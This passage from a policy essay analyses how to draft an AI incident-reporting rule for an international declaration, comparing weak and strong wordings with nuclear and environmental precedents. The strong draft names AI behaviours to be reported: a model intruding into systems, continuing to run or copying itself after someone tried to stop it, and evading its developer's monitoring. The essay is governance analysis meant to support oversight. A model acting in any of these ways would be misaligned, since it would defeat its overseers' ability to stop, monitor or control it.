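The "precursor signals" wording goes further than SB 53, which generally requires actual harm before a company must report. A legislator who adopted it would extend reporting to near misses, which are often the best source of warnings. Aviation investigators study them routinely.

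### Rewriting the reporting sentence

A reporting rule needs to specify what triggers a report, who files it, who receives it and when it is due. The Paris sentence hints at each of these but settles none of them. The drafts below are invented examples of wording that could appear in a nonbinding declaration.

A weak version:

> Governments encourage developers to share timely information on significant AI control incidents with relevant authorities, where appropriate.

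A strong version:

> Each developer will notify the authority named by each signatory government in whose territory it offers any model. It will do so within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that one of its models, including a model in training or internal use, has (a) entered a computer system without the owner's permission, (b) kept running or copied itself after an authorised person tried to stop it, or (c) evaded its developer's monitoring, except in a test designed to provoke evasion. Developers will report these events whether or not they caused harm. An authority that receives a notice will pass it within 24 hours to any other state where an affected system is located.

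| | Paris sentence | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "serious" incidents and "material precursor signals" | "significant" incidents | Three kinds of event, with or without harm |
| Reporter | Companies or governments | Developers | Each developer, then the authorities |
| Recipient | Companies or governments | "relevant authorities" | Named authorities, then affected states |
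| Deadline | "timely" | "timely" | 72 hours, then 24 hours |
| What a treaty drafter receives | A subject and an undefined term | The same term and two qualifiers | A rule that needs "shall" in place of "will" |

The weak version improves on the Paris sentence by making developers the ones who report. It is otherwise worse, because it drops the precursor signals and the words "where appropriate" let a developer decide that a report is unnecessary.

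The strong version names events that an engineer could recognise from a log. Event (a) covers intrusions directed by a criminal as well as those a model begins by itself, because a company may not know within 72 hours which kind it faces. The July attack on Hugging Face would fall under (a) even if people disagreed about whether it involved a loss of control. The test is whether the developer has "reasonable grounds" to believe that an event has happened, whereas the duty to inform that governments deleted from the Stockholm Declaration in 1972 depended largely on a state's own belief.

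Deciding who should receive the reports was the hardest part of the drafting. Reporting to the developer's home government would follow the nuclear convention, where the state responsible for the reactor gives notice, but it would have left OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft with nobody to notify, because their home government did not sign. Reporting to every signatory government where a company does business avoids this problem but means more paperwork. The nuclear convention also has the IAEA to receive notices and pass them on, and AI has no comparable body.

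Neither version lists what a notice must contain. Such a list may be the most useful addition, because the 1986 negotiators took all seven items in the nuclear guidelines and expanded them. An AI list could begin with the model's name, the systems it reached, the safeguards that failed and whether the model is still running.

After a serious accident, diplomats might have only a few months to write a treaty. If they started from the weak version, they would have to negotiate all four elements in that time, and would probably keep "significant", as their predecessors kept "significance" after Chernobyl. If they started from the strong version, they could spend the time fixing its faults. Judging by test results from the UK's AI Security Institute, they would quickly find that the three triggers could produce more notices than a small office could read. They might then limit (a) to systems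 outside the developer's own network.

The strong version, with its 72-hour deadlines, would also have attracted fewer signatures in November, perhaps from three companies instead of nine. A clear rule gives its opponents something definite to reverse, as the seeds Undertaking did.

### What negotiators can do with a phrase

Diplomats who dislike a phrase have several ways to deal with it besides accepting it as it stands.

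Drafters can define a vague term, but doing so takes time and exposes disagreements that the vagueness would have hidden. When the Commission on Human Rights tried to settle the terms on which governments could take property, it ended up with no article at all. Leaving the term undefined saves the agreement but lets whoever applies the text first choose the meaning. For AI, that will usually be a developer's own lawyers.

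A declaration could state the rule and leave the details, such as the list of reportable events or the contents of a notice, to a technical annex that can be revised. The Paris signatories have already promised common standards that "keep pace with advances" in the technology, so an annex would fit their plan. The main question is who can change it. A consensus rule like the Rotterdam Convention's lets one government block a change, while majority votes like those at Codex can leave almost half the voters opposed. The European Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold by itself, which is faster but gives other governments no vote.

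A government can also record an interpretive statement. The United States did this at Rio in 1992 to avoid accepting liability, but in 2025 the International Court of Justice still used the principle in question to interpret every state's duties. In Paris, France or Finland could have stated that "national authorities" includes EU bodies. Such a statement is easy to make, but it reveals to everyone else where the text is weak.

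The Paris signatories did not disclaim legal effect, which is the most common precaution. They may have thought it unnecessary, since companies signed alongside governments and a treaty in the ordinary sense is an agreement between states. A disclaimer prevents an argument over whether the text is a treaty, but it would not stop courts and tribunals from using the text to interpret binding law. Suriname's vote for the nonbinding declaration on Indigenous peoples counted against it in court eleven weeks later, and an optional Codex text helped to decide the sardines case. Companies face a further risk because, in many countries, a business that publicly promises one thing and does another may break consumer protection law, whatever the legal status of the promise.

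The last option is to refuse, as the United States, China, Google and Meta have done. They will have lost nothing if the text leads nowhere, but if it becomes the starting point for a treaty, others will have chosen the wording. Refusal also protects a state less than its officials may think. Declining to sign does not amount to the clear, persistent objection that would exempt a state from a new customary rule, particularly when the US Treasury Secretary attended the meeting. No practice yet exists that could create such a rule, so the United States has plenty of time to object.

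### When vague wording is the better choice

The best argument for vague terms is that the technology changes quickly. The OECD had to replace "human-defined objectives" after four years, and the American statute that copied the phrase still has it. A definition of "loss of control" written in 2023 would probably have described a single chatbot disobeying its user, and would have been a poor fit for hundreds of bots leaving a test area together.

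Precise limits also encourage companies to stay just within them. For example, a company may be able to stay under the states' computing threshold by distilling a larger model, but it cannot avoid a vague standard like "serious" that way.

Vague duties can also expand to cover new problems. The duty of states to take proper care not to harm their neighbours' environment sets no numerical limit, so in 2025 the International Court of Justice could apply it to greenhouse gases, which nobody at the Trail Smelter arbitration had in mind.

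But that growth took more than eighty years and depended on courts that could hear disputes between states. No international court has a comparable role for AI, and the companies know far more about their models than any judge would. In the meantime, each company decides what a vague rule means when it applies it, and a few years of this could settle the practice before a court interprets the phrase.

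Rapid progress in AI is therefore a better reason for being vague about some terms than about others. A number such as 10^26 or a list of dangerous capabilities goes out of date quickly and belongs in an annex. The events in the strong version should last longer, because entering someone else's computer without permission will mean much the same whatever kind of model does it. Deadlines and recipients hardly depend on the technology, so rapid progress does not explain why the signatories in Paris left those open too.
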